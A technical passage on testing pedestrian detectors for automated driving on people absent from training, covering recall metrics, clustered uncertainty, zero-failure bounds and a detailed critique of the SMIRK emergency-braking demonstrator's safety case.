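Recall by box treats every annotated box as a separate trial, so people who are in view for longer carry more weight. Suppose a man waits at a crossing for 900 frames and the detector finds him in all of them, while a child runs across in 100 frames and the detector finds her in 50. Recall by box is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Recall by instance weights each person equally, so it is the average of the man's 100% and the child's 50%, or 75%. Recall by box is useful for studying the effects of distance and occlusion, which change from frame to frame, but claims about people the detector was not trained on should use recall by instance.

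Even a person's average recall over all frames leaves out the order of the misses, which can determine whether a car reacts in time. The tester counts an encounter, meaning one vehicle's approach to one pedestrian, as a success if the detector finds the person early and steadily enough for the car to react. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead. The tracking software, which links detections over time, loses the object after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. With those numbers, a detector that misses every fifth frame of a 100-frame approach has 80% recall and never loses the object, while one with 86% recall leads to a crash if its 14 misses come in a row at the critical moment.

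*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports the same pattern in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Collisions depended much more on how long the vehicle ahead went undetected at a time than on the share of frames in which it was detected. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough. The simulations tested detection of vehicles, but the tracking problem is similar for pedestrians.

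Counting by encounter comes closest to what a safety engineer needs to know. It also requires the most work from the tester, who must specify in advance how many consecutive frames the function needs and by what distance. Several encounters with one person are no more independent than frames are if the person wears the same clothes each time.

### How much evidence is in ten thousand boxes?

Suppose a test set contains 20 unseen pedestrians with 500 frames each, and the detector finds 9,700 of the 10,000 annotated boxes. The textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion p from n independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives 0.17 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 97% plus or minus 0.3 points. (A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, captures the true value 95% of the time.)

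That interval is far too narrow, because the trials are not independent. *The missing link* (2021), which describes how to argue for the safety of a perception component, explains when errors persist between frames. Disturbances from rain or snow can vary independently from one frame to the next, but a problem caused by reflections off an oncoming car recurs in every frame because the car's surface stays the same. An unfamiliar coat, the kind of novelty a recall test is meant to cover, also stays the same, so if the detector fails on it in one frame, it will probably fail in the next.

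The within-person correlation ρ measures how far the outcomes for one person go together. It is 0 if a miss in one frame gives no information about that person's other frames, and 1 if the detector finds each person either always or never. With m frames per person, the variance of the estimated recall is larger than the textbook value by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

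For ρ = 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.3, or about 151. Dividing 10,000 boxes by 151 gives an effective sample of about 66 independent boxes. This widens the 95% interval from 0.3 points either way to about 4.

A correlation of 0.3 can arise under ordinary conditions, for instance if the detector misses one of the 20 people in 210 of 500 frames and each of the other 19 in about 5. Most of the 300 misses then come from one person, and recall would have been about 99% without that person.

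Adding frames of the same people barely helps. With ρ = 0.3, the effective sample for 20 people can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many frames each has. Using 40 people with 250 frames each keeps the total at 10,000 boxes but doubles the effective sample to about 132 and narrows the interval to about 3 points either way. Annotating only 10 well-spaced frames for each of the original 20 people would still give an effective sample of 54, with a fiftieth of the annotation work. The formula uses the same correlation for every pair of frames, but neighbouring frames are more alike than distant ones, so if anything it understates the advantage of well-spaced frames.

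Testers can avoid estimating ρ by calculating a clustered standard error directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tests of language models, where several questions often concern the same passage of text. For pedestrians, the tester scores each box 1 or 0, subtracts the overall recall, and adds up the results for each person. The tester then squares these totals, sums the squares over all people, takes the square root and divides by the number of boxes. The result closely approximates the clustered standard error. On one reading test, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. In the pedestrian example the ratio is about 12, because each person contributes 500 frames.

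Someone judging a published result may know only the number of people and boxes. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* handles a similar lack of data by repeating the calculation for correlations from 0 to 0.5 and recording the weakest correlation at which each result would lose statistical significance. Nobody should rely on a recall gap that loses significance at a correlation of 0.01.

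The simple interval can also extend past 100% when recall is high. In the example, it runs from about 93% to 101%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0% and 100%, runs from about 90% to 99% for an effective sample of 66. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023), a study of face recognition, found that of the methods it compared, only Wilson intervals corrected for dependence were reliable when error rates were low and samples overlapped.

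When the seen and unseen groups are separate, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the seen group also has 20 people, 500 frames each and the same correlation, the 2-point gap has an interval of nearly 5 points either way, so recall could be almost 7 points lower on unseen people than on seen people, or almost 3 points higher. Treating the boxes as independent would shrink the interval to 0.4 points either way and make the gap look proven.

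### When the detector misses nobody

Small tests often end with no misses, and the formula for the standard error then gives zero, as if recall were certainly 100%. An exact calculation is available instead. If the true share of pedestrians whom the detector misses is π, the chance of missing none of n randomly drawn people is (1 − π)ⁿ. The largest π that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

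upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20 the limit is 13.9%, so a detector that finds all 20 unseen pedestrians could still miss up to about 14% of such people. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials, where a few patients without side effects can make a treatment look harmless. They also use it to plan the size of a study. To support the claim that the detector misses fewer than 3% of unseen pedestrians, a tester needs 99 people without a miss, or 299 for fewer than 1%. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a common shortcut that approximates the limit by dividing 3 by the number of people.

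The n in this formula is the number of people, not frames, so the tester needs a rule for when a whole person counts as missed. The people must also be a random draw from the population in the claim, so a test on 20 colleagues in borrowed reflective vests gives no bound for road workers. A bound for a mixed group doesn't apply to each subgroup. If 20 adults and children together give a bound of 14%, and 5 of them are children, the bound for children alone is 45%.

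### Resampling people and testing pairs

The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation. For the 20 unseen pedestrians, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 20 people at random from the 20 in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Include all the frames of each person drawn, as many times as that person was drawn.
3. Calculate recall on this artificial test set.
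4. Repeat a few thousand times, sort the results, and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

It is important to resample people rather than individual bounding boxes. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* explains why for medical scans with several lesions per patient, where the patient is a random factor but a lesion within the patient is not. Similarly, a new pedestrian test would bring new people, each with a whole series of frames.

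In the example with one difficult person, that person is absent from about 36% of the artificial test sets, and recall on those sets is about 99%. Recall is 97% when a set includes the person once, and about 95% or 93% when it includes them two or three times. The resulting interval is roughly 93% to 99%. To get an interval for the gap between separate groups, the tester resamples the people in each group and calculates the difference each time.

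When the test set contains few people, the bootstrap understates the uncertainty, because it only resamples those people and cannot produce anyone harder to detect than the hardest of them. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, tested it on simulated medical trials with 6, 12 or 24 clusters in each group. Bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 86.4% to 93.8% of the time, compared with 93.5% to 94.8% for intervals based on a clustered standard error. Flynn and Peters suggest considering the bootstrap only with at least 24 clusters per group. Their data were costs, not hits and misses, but both tend to be skewed by a few extreme patients or pedestrians. With 20 people, the corrected Wilson interval is the better choice. If the detector misses nobody, every bootstrap sample has 100% recall,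 so the bootstrap cannot show any uncertainty.

Paired scenes allow a more precise comparison. In the earlier example of 200 such scenes, the detector found only the seen person in 18 and only the unseen one in 6. The other 176 scenes had the same outcome for both people, so they don't show which person is harder to detect. If the assets were equally hard, each of the remaining 24 scenes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, would have a probability of about 2.3%. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

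Pairing also narrows the interval around the gap of 6 points. If the tester ignored the pairs, the interval would run from −0.6 to 12.6 points and include zero. With the pairs, it runs from about 1.3 to 10.7. The difficulty of each scene affects both sides of the comparison, so it largely cancels out in the difference. Miller recommends paired differences for the same reason when two language models answer the same questions.

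However, the calculation treats the 200 scenes as independent. If they all show the same two assets, the result applies only to those two. If they show 20 different pairs in 10 scenes each, each pair is a cluster. The tester should then sum the differences over each pair's 10 scenes and calculate a clustered standard error from the totals, or resample whole pairs. Pairs that share an asset are also dependent, so the simplest design uses each asset in only one pair.

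### Which pedestrians should count

Missing a person 100 metres away usually does no harm, because the detector will have many more chances to detect them. If most pedestrians in the test set are far away, recall mainly measures performance on people the vehicle doesn't yet need to react to, and averaging can hide a gap at close range.

Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, in *From Evaluation to Verification*, propose using distance as a stand-in for relevance. They trained a network to mark pedestrians pixel by pixel in images from the CARLA simulator and tested it on 486 images, in which pedestrians appeared 1,196 times at distances of 2 to 120 metres. The average IoU fell roughly in a straight line as distance grew. They also calculated the greatest distance within which every pedestrian reached a given IoU. With a required IoU of 0.15, the network missed nobody within 54 metres, and with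 0.5 that distance fell to 33 metres.

An engineer can compare such a distance directly with the car's stopping distance, which is impossible with an average over all pedestrians. To measure a recall gap, the tester could calculate the distance separately for seen and unseen people. Both groups must be the same size, because the single worst case determines the result, so a larger test set tends to give a shorter distance even if the detector is unchanged. One faulty annotation can also determine the result. Lyssenko and colleagues traced an outlier near 52 metres to their own data processing, which had put two people at very different distances into one box. A more robust figure to report alongside the distance is recall in distance slices, for instance every 10 metres, with an uncertainty interval for each.

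Feifel and colleagues, who first presented their method at a 2022 workshop, derive the relevant range from braking. They add the distance a car covers in 0.4 seconds of processing, the braking distance on a slippery road and 6 metres of fixed allowances. At 30 km/h the total is 22 metres. A person 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels high in the Cityscapes images, on which the CityPersons benchmark rests. They then sort the annotated boxes of its validation set into five categories:

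| Category | Meaning | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | clearly visible, at least 190 pixels high | 348 |
| Background | clearly visible, smaller | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | partly hidden by objects or the image edge | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | partly hidden by other people | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | partly hidden by both | 130 |

The 190-pixel limit is a problem when testing a detector on children it was not trained on. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches that height in the image only at about 14 metres, so a child at 20 metres counts as background, although the car needs just as much room to stop. The same applies to wheelchair users, who are lower than standing adults. Testers should therefore use measured distance where they have it, for example from a simulator or laser scanner. The limit also depends on speed, since by the same formula a car at 50 km/h needs 45 metres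 to stop.

For each category, Feifel and colleagues calculate a filtered log-average miss rate, which includes only the pedestrians in that category. A variant fixes ghost detections per image in place of all false positives. They trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and found that the ranking depends on who counts. The average miss rates, in percent, were:

| Network design | "Reasonable" subset | Foreground | Foreground, ghost detections only |
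|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The design with the worst score on the customary "reasonable" subset ranks second for pedestrians in the foreground, and MDLA-UP-34 drops from second to last when only ghost detections count. Smaller pedestrians in the background dominate the customary score. However, some of the differences are too small to distinguish from noise. With ghost detections, the 95% intervals of the first and last designs in the table overlap, at 1.2 to 2.0 and 1.2 to 2.5.

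Those intervals describe how much results vary when the same design is retrained from a different random start. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of pedestrians, since all 44 detectors were tested on the same validation set. Someone testing the one network in a finished car needs to measure only the uncertainty from the choice of pedestrians, but someone claiming that a network design works well on unseen people needs to measure both, which means training and testing the design several times.

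The log-average miss rate, filtered or not, still averages over thresholds, so Feifel and colleagues also look for a single operating point. They take the threshold at which a detector's foreground miss rate is lowest and treat it as an upper bound, since a higher threshold would miss people close to the car. This bound varied greatly even between training runs of the same design, so each trained detector needs its own. The number of false alarms at this threshold also varied, and the lowest was 0.48 ghost detections per image, or about one in every two images. Seven of the 44 detectors missed a foreground pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01.

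The highest foreground miss rate at the bound was 0.29%, or one box out of 348. By the zero-failure formula, even a detector that found all 348 could miss up to 0.9% of such pedestrians, assuming that each box shows a different, randomly drawn person. The real uncertainty is larger because the same boxes were also used to choose the threshold. For a recall test, the tester should calculate the bound on validation data and then apply it unchanged to the seen and unseen pedestrians.

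## A worked example: the SMIRK emergency-braking demonstrator

Carmakers seldom publish their tests in full, but a Swedish research project has done so for SMIRK, its own small experimental system that brakes for pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence includes a test on simulated pedestrians that the team kept out of training.

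SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. RISE, the research institute that maintains the code, forbids any use in real vehicles. The detector is YOLOv5s, a small, fast network with about 7.5 million parameters. Newer designs have replaced it, so its recall can't be used to estimate that of current detectors. But the test's design and its problems would be much the same with any network.

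### What SMIRK has to do

A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to the detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network and a few plausibility rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians in mid-air, check the result and can overrule it. Borg and colleagues call these checks the safety cage. If the detection passes, SMIRK brakes at full power.

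SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 50 metres "irrespective of their appearance", a claim that a test on unseen people should support. Other requirements set numerical limits on misses and false alarms. All of the requirements apply only to upright people, not to anyone sitting or lying on the road.

SMIRK's operating domain is very narrow, a single-lane country road through green fields on a clear day, with the sun overhead and no other traffic. The car drives at up to 70 km/h and meets at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions so they could finish the whole safety case.

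The SMIRK team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage ends with its own argument, and together they draw on 34 documents, data sets and other items. AMLAS requires three separate sets of data: development data for building the model, internal test data for checking it, and verification data, which must not influence training in any way.

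### Eight figures on the same paths

The simulator's catalogue offered eight human figures and five geometric shapes. The shapes stand for objects that should not make the car brake. The team assigned each figure and shape to one set only:

| Data | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | man in casual clothes (P2), woman in business casual (P3), man in business clothes (P6) | cylinder |
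| Internal test | woman in casual clothes (P1), man in business casual (P4) | sphere, cone |
| Verification | woman in business clothes (P5), child (P7), male construction worker (P8) | cube, pyramid |

Every figure went through the same 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of the 616, the figure crossed the road from the left or right at one of four speeds and seven angles, starting from one of ten distances between 10 and 100 metres. In the other 56, it moved along the road, towards the car or away from it. The car stood still while the simulator recorded ten frames a second. The images are publicly available in RISE's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, with a bounding box and a pixel mask for each moving object.

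The design is strong. The team split the data by 3D model and trained the detector from random weights. Engineers from Infotiv, which took no part in developing the model, ran the verification. All figures follow the same paths under the same light, as in a paired test.

The team trained the detector on about 80% of the development data and kept the rest for validation, without splitting any video sequence between the two. The validation images therefore show figures from the training data in new sequences, and recall on these images is the baseline for measuring the recall gap on unseen figures. The team set the confidence threshold at 0.448 to give 0.001 false positives per image (FPPI) on the 27,843 validation images, then used the same threshold on the unseen figures.

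### Recall on the unseen figures

These are the results for the detector alone, without the safety cage:

| | Validation | Internal test | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | seen | unseen | unseen |
| Images | 27,843 | 139,526 | 208,884 |
| Recall, all distances | not reported | 99.86% | 97.90% |
| Recall within 80 m | not reported | 99.83% | 99.86% |
| Recall within 50 m | not reported | 99.70% | 99.81% |
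| FPPI within 80 m | 0.001 (target) | 0.0042 | 0.0021 |

The recall gap cannot be calculated because Borg and colleagues give no recall for the validation images. They wanted to show that the detector meets fixed requirements, and for that they needed only the results on unseen figures. Within 80 metres, recall on unseen figures is so high that the gap would be less than 0.2 points even if the detector found every seen figure. Beyond 80 metres, the gap is unknown. The code includes an evaluation command, so anyone with the list of validation images could get the missing recall in one run.

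Across all distances, recall is two percentage points lower in verification than in the internal test, and almost all of the difference comes from the child at long range. Of the 4,255 misses in verification, 4,035 are frames of the child more than 80 metres away, where recall on the child is 76%. The two adults account for 10 misses at that range. Within 80 metres, the detector finds the child in 99.8% of frames, about as often as it finds the adults.

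The authors attribute the long-range misses to the few pixels that a distant child covers. That is plausible, but the training data contain no children, so the test cannot separate the effect of a child's small size in the image from the effect of never having trained on children. The misses do not violate any requirement, since the numerical limits apply only up to 80 metres.

A figure's position in the image affects recall more than the choice of figure does. When a figure touches the edge of the image as it enters or leaves the view, recall is 78% in the internal test and 84% in verification. These frames are rare, but they contain 169 of the 191 misses in the internal test.

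As written, the scoring rule counts a box with an intersection over union (IoU) below 0.5 as a false positive, and counts a miss only if the detector draws no box at all. A badly placed box would then drop out of the recall calculation, which would raise recall. However, the published counts suggest that the team's software counted badly placed boxes as misses too, because in both test sets the hits and misses add up exactly to the number of images with a pedestrian. In any case, moving all 534 false positives from the verification scenarios with people into or out of the misses would change overall recall by less than 0.3 points.

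Borg and colleagues report that their team found the rule hard to grasp, because people kept asking how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. In one of their examples, a box around a person has an IoU of 0.3, and the annotated box is too large, probably because of a single stray pixel, but braking for that person would still be correct.

### Three figures and an empty field

The 202,712 annotated boxes in the verification data come from only three pedestrian figures, so the effective sample for a claim about new people is close to three. Even if those three were a random draw from a wider population and the detector handled all of them, it could still fail on up to 63% of that population by the zero-failure formula. Adding the two figures from the internal test lowers that limit only to 45%.

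On one reading, sample size does not matter, because the team defined the pedestrians in SMIRK's operating domain by looking through the simulator's catalogue. The eight figures are then the whole population, and the tests cover all of them. This is legitimate for a system that will never leave the simulator, but it means that "irrespective of their appearance" refers to only eight appearances. The only child is a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt, and the only construction worker is a man.

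The team compared the mix of pedestrian figures in SMIRK with Swedish accident statistics. People under 20 make up 12% of pedestrians killed, and the one child makes up 12.5% of the SMIRK figures. The shares are close, but the detector's performance on children still depends on a single child figure.

The detector's high recall in this test may also come from boxing almost anything that stands out from the background, rather than from recognising people. A network can score well this way because a person is the only thing on the road in most training images. The false positives are consistent with this explanation. Subtracting the images of people from the published totals leaves 1,000 images from the sphere and cone scenarios, with 688 false positives, and 1,000 from the cube and pyramid scenarios, with 456. The detector therefore labelled shapes as pedestrians in a large share of these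 images, even though its threshold was chosen to make false alarms rare.

The threshold had looked safe because the only shape in the validation data was the cylinder, which was also in the training data. Borg and colleagues recognise in their lessons learned that nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there, so the detector sees few examples of objects that are not pedestrians. In their experiments, the model needed the cylinder images to learn to tell people from shapes at all. Images from real roads would contain poles, bins and bushes without anyone adding them, and a detector that marked them all as pedestrians would exceed its limit on false alarms. To pass, it would have to be more selective, which could lower its recall on unusual people.

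### The safety cage and the construction worker

Without the cage, SMIRK exceeds its limit on false alarms in both tests. The cage's main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's version was trained on the development images, so it rebuilds familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly. It works as follows:

1. The software cuts out the contents of the detector's box and stretches them to the average proportions of a pedestrian in the development data.
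2. The autoencoder compresses this crop to 1,024 numbers and rebuilds it from them.
3. The software calculates the mean squared difference between the crop and the rebuilt version.
4. If the difference is above 0.004, the cage rejects the detection and the car does not brake.

The team first fed the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but a shape on the road changed the result too little to detect, so they switched to crops. They also turned the cage off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people. Since each scenario contains only one object, an object rejected in one frame stays rejected ("once an anomaly, always an anomaly").

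The cage rejected every shape. But it can also discard a correct detection of somebody who looks unlike the three figures in the development data, and the verification results show that it did:

| | Woman in business clothes | Child | Construction worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall without the cage | 99.89% | 93.89% | 99.92% |
| Recall with the cage | 99.87% | 93.59% | 96.15% |
| Correct detections discarded | 13 | 203 | 2,546 |

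Without the cage, the detector finds the construction worker more reliably than any other figure, but he accounts for 92% of the correct detections that the cage discards. (The paper lists him under "male pedestrians" because he is the only man in the verification data.) The internal test did not reveal this problem. Both of its figures wear ordinary clothes, and the cage discarded only 21 of their 134,948 correct detections.

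All the discarded detections lie within 50 metres, the range in which SMIRK may miss no more than 7%. The paper does not give the worker's results for this range, but we can estimate them. He follows the same paths as the woman, so each of them should appear in about 29,000 frames at this range. The cage therefore discards detections of him in roughly 9% of those frames, which is over the limit. His share of misses stays above 8% even if we divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian, as the authors do.

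The averages over all three figures hide this:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per image within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about the limit in the last row. The written requirement allows such failures in only 1% of windows, but the results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK with the cage fails in 2.3% of windows, so it meets only the looser limit. The rise from 0.13% without the cage shows that many rejections come close together in time, since a single miss cannot fail a window. A few of the paper's printed recalls are also wrong. For example, it reports recall within 50 metres as 98.05% with the cage, but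 the counts give 96.6%.

The rule about anomalies makes the first frames decisive in a moving car. If the cage rejects the worker when the radar first reports a likely collision, SMIRK will not brake for him for the rest of the encounter, even if he looks normal in later frames.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all requirements. They examine only the child separately, calling it the most troublesome slice, and show that the limits hold for it within the required distances. They do not discuss the worker. In their lessons learned, they discuss which pixels to give the autoencoder and expect future designs to combine several crops, but they do not mention the loss of correctly detected people.

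The safety argument's general answer is that when the cage rejects something, the acceptable response is to leave control with the driver and not brake. The team's hazard analysis supports this choice by rating a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and unnecessary braking as almost uncontrollable. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021), which describes the plans for SMIRK, gives the same reason and names rear-end collisions as the danger of unnecessary braking.

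That reasoning is sound for many driver-assistance functions, but it fits SMIRK poorly. SMIRK's operating domain has no other traffic, so no one can hit the car from behind when it brakes. SMIRK also has no display or sound to tell the driver that it detected a person and then rejected the detection. Emergency braking is meant for drivers who are not watching the road, so the system cannot rely on them to brake.

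### From frames to braking

The team also tested the whole system with the car moving. They varied the figure, its starting point, distance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car, which allowed 2,430 combinations. They selected 25 that cover every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car. In all 25, SMIRK started braking at the first frame in which the radar indicated a likely collision. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at nearly its full speed of 16 metres a second. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres a second before impact.

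SMIRK detected the pedestrian immediately in both collisions, so better recall would not have prevented them. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with shapes, and it also passed a second round in which the team varied all numerical settings by up to 10%.

The 25 scenarios are a weaker test of unseen people than the image tests. Four use the man in business clothes (P6), who was in the training data, nine use the two figures from the internal test, and the other twelve use the three verification figures. The construction worker appears in four, and SMIRK braked for him each time. This is little reassurance, because if the cage rejected him in 9% of encounters, SMIRK would still pass four independent tests about 69% of the time, and all eight tests across both rounds nearly half the time.

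In the AMLAS argument, the claim that SMIRK meets its requirements rests partly on a claim that the verification data are sufficient to check them. The data were sufficient for the construction worker, because they contain thousands of frames of him at close range. But the team compared the limits with averages over all figures and with separate results for the child. Checking each limit for each figure, with the cage switched on, would have revealed the failure without any new images.

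## How large the published drops are

In published tests, pedestrian detectors have scored anywhere from slightly better on unfamiliar people than on familiar ones to 77 points worse. No single figure is typical, because the size of the drop depends on how the test differs from the training data, how varied the training data were, how well the detector performed on familiar people and which metric the testers chose.

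Few of the tests hold out pedestrians in the way described above. Most researchers run a finished detector on a second dataset, which differs in much more than the people. Others compare groups of people that all appear in the training data, some more often than others. The results can help a tester judge whether a new figure is surprising, but they rarely predict the outcome of a properly held-out test.

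### Two possible starting values

The drop in a detector's score on a second dataset can be measured from either of two baselines. One is the detector's score on test images from the dataset it was trained on. The other is the score that a detector of the same design reaches on the second dataset after training on it.

Whether performance dropped can depend on which of the two comparisons is used. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, trained a detector called Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons. Its log-average miss rate was 11.2% on CityPersons and 8.8% on Caltech, a benchmark of video from a car in Los Angeles. The detector therefore did 2.4 points better on Caltech than on the dataset it was trained on, presumably because Caltech is easier. But the same design had a miss rate of 6.2% on Caltech when trained there, 2.6 points better than the detector trained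 on CityPersons.

The home comparison follows the definition of the recall gap, but the drop it measures reflects any difference in difficulty between the two test sets as well as novelty. Comparing two detectors on one test set avoids this problem, but one detector's training set may be larger or better annotated. From here on, drops are relative to the home score unless stated otherwise.

Most of these studies report the log-average miss rate, where lower is better. It is measured at the same false-positive rates on every test set, so the detector's confidence threshold can change from one set to the next. A car uses a single threshold, so the metric can understate how far recall would fall on the road.

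### New people on familiar streets

Figures for the mildest kind of novelty, a new person of a familiar type, are hard to find because ordinary benchmark scores already come from such people. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) has 18 cities in its training set, three in its validation set and six in its test set, so its detector's miss rate of 12.8% on the validation images is for new people in new cities. There is no matching score for people from the training images, so the recall gap is unknown. In SMIRK's tests, the gap was less than 0.2 points within 80 metres, but those tests used only simulated figures in an empty landscape.

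KITTI gives a rough indication for real people. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned two thirds of its images to training and one third to testing. They treated each person in KITTI as unique because the frames are far apart in time, but the hash comparison described earlier found hundreds of matching image pairs across another KITTI split, so some of their test pedestrians probably also appear in the training images. Their KITTI-trained detector had a miss rate of 8.4%, compared with 8.7% for a detector trained on CityPersons, whose images include none of these people.

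A difference of 0.3 points suggests that training on KITTI, perhaps on some of the same people, gave little advantage. The evidence is weak because CityPersons has three times as many different pedestrians as KITTI, and that variety may have made up for what the detector lost on unfamiliar streets.

### Unfamiliar poses, children and mobility aids

Studies of appearance types seldom remove a type from the training data. They usually run existing detectors and compare miss rates between groups. This measures how hard each group is to detect, but doesn't show whether a group is hard to detect because it is new to the detector.

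*Beyond Overall Accuracy* did this for poses and hidden body parts, with eight detectors and 194,909 annotated pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. These are the differences in miss rate at a confidence threshold of 0.25, averaged over the detectors:

| Missed more often | Compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| legs straight and together | legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| arms fairly straight | an elbow bent by 90 degrees or more | 4.9 |
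| side view | front view | 3.0 |
| side view | back view | 6.3 |
| an ankle, knee or hip hidden | the same joint visible | 21.1 |
| a wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | the same joint visible | 12.2 |
| an eye, ear or the nose hidden | the same feature visible | 4.7 |

Ordinary street images are full of people standing, walking and passing behind cars, so all of these groups appeared in training. Rarity in the training images doesn't explain all the differences. People with straight arms make up 74.7% of the test data and are probably just as common there, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. Straight arms, closed legs and a side view all make a person's outline narrower, which may explain why the detectors missed more of these people. Every difference in pose kept its direction when the researchers repeated the tests on pedestrians more than 110 pixels high,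 so size in the image is not the cause.

These differences of 3 to 7 points arose although nothing new was deliberately introduced. A tester who finds a gap of that size between pedestrians seen in training and unseen ones should check whether the two groups stand, walk and face the camera in the same way. If more of the unseen people are waiting at the kerb with their legs together, their posture could account for much of the gap.

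The confidence threshold also changes the gap. YOLOv12-X, a general object detector released in 2025, missed people with their legs together more often, and the difference was 4.6 percentage points when every box counted, 12.1 at a threshold of 0.25 and 15.7 at 0.75.

Researchers have studied children more than any other group. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets and found that the miss rate was significantly higher for children than for adults in 30 of the 32 combinations, and 20.14% higher overall. If that is a difference in percentage points, as is usual in fairness studies, the detectors miss about 20 more of every 100 children than of every 100 adults. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that detectors were clearly worse at detecting children. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* summarises that result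 as 1.3 to 1.4 times as many misses for children as for adults.

Both studies audited existing detectors and did not train new ones without children. Ordinary street images contain some children, so children were probably rare in the training data but not absent. *Bias Behind the Wheel* also notes that children, like missed pedestrians in general, tend to have smaller boxes. A detector could miss many children because they cover few pixels, and more training images of children would only partly fix that. Even when a group is completely absent from training, the gap need not be large, as with SMIRK's single simulated child within 80 metres.

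The evidence on mobility aids comes from Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, a dataset of more than 28,000 annotated images from a university car park in Montréal. Graduate students took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes while a camera filmed them from a pole 4 metres high. The team defined nine categories, such as cane users and people in self-propelled wheelchairs, and trained seven detectors on all of them. One of the best, YOLOX, reached these values of mAP, where higher is better:

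| Category | mAP |
|---|---|
| person pushing someone in a wheelchair, as a group | 74.4 |
| person in a self-propelled wheelchair | 72.2 |
| person resting with a walker | 53.9 |
| pedestrian without a mobility aid | 44.1 |
| person walking with a walker | 34.4 |
| person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3 |
| cane user | 8.8 |

After training on them, the detector did better on wheelchair users than on pedestrians without an aid, so wheelchair users are not inherently hard to detect, at least for this camera and these few wheelchairs. Liu and colleagues report frequent confusion between cane users and pedestrians without an aid. Because mAP counts a wrong category as an error, the low figure for cane users does not mean that the detector missed them. A braking function would respond to the person in either category.

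No one in this test was strictly unseen. The training data included all nine categories, and one of the three videos supplied 13,248 training frames and 799 test frames. The students also swapped aids within each session, so the same person could appear in training with a cane and in the test in a wheelchair. A tester could get closer to a held-out test by merging the nine categories into one and running a street-trained detector on the images without retraining it. Even then, both the high camera angle and the wheelchairs would be new to the detector.

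### New cities and cameras

The largest body of evidence comes from tests on a second dataset. Zhang and colleagues created CityPersons partly because existing benchmarks each came from a single city in a single season. They trained the same detector, an adapted version of the general-purpose Faster R-CNN, on three datasets in turn and tested it on all of them. The table gives log-average miss rates in percent, with the home scores in bold:

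| Trained on | Tested on Caltech | Tested on KITTI | Tested on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | **10.3** | 10.5 | 46.9 |
| KITTI | 46.9 | **8.4** | 51.2 |
| CityPersons | 21.2 | 8.7 | **12.8** |

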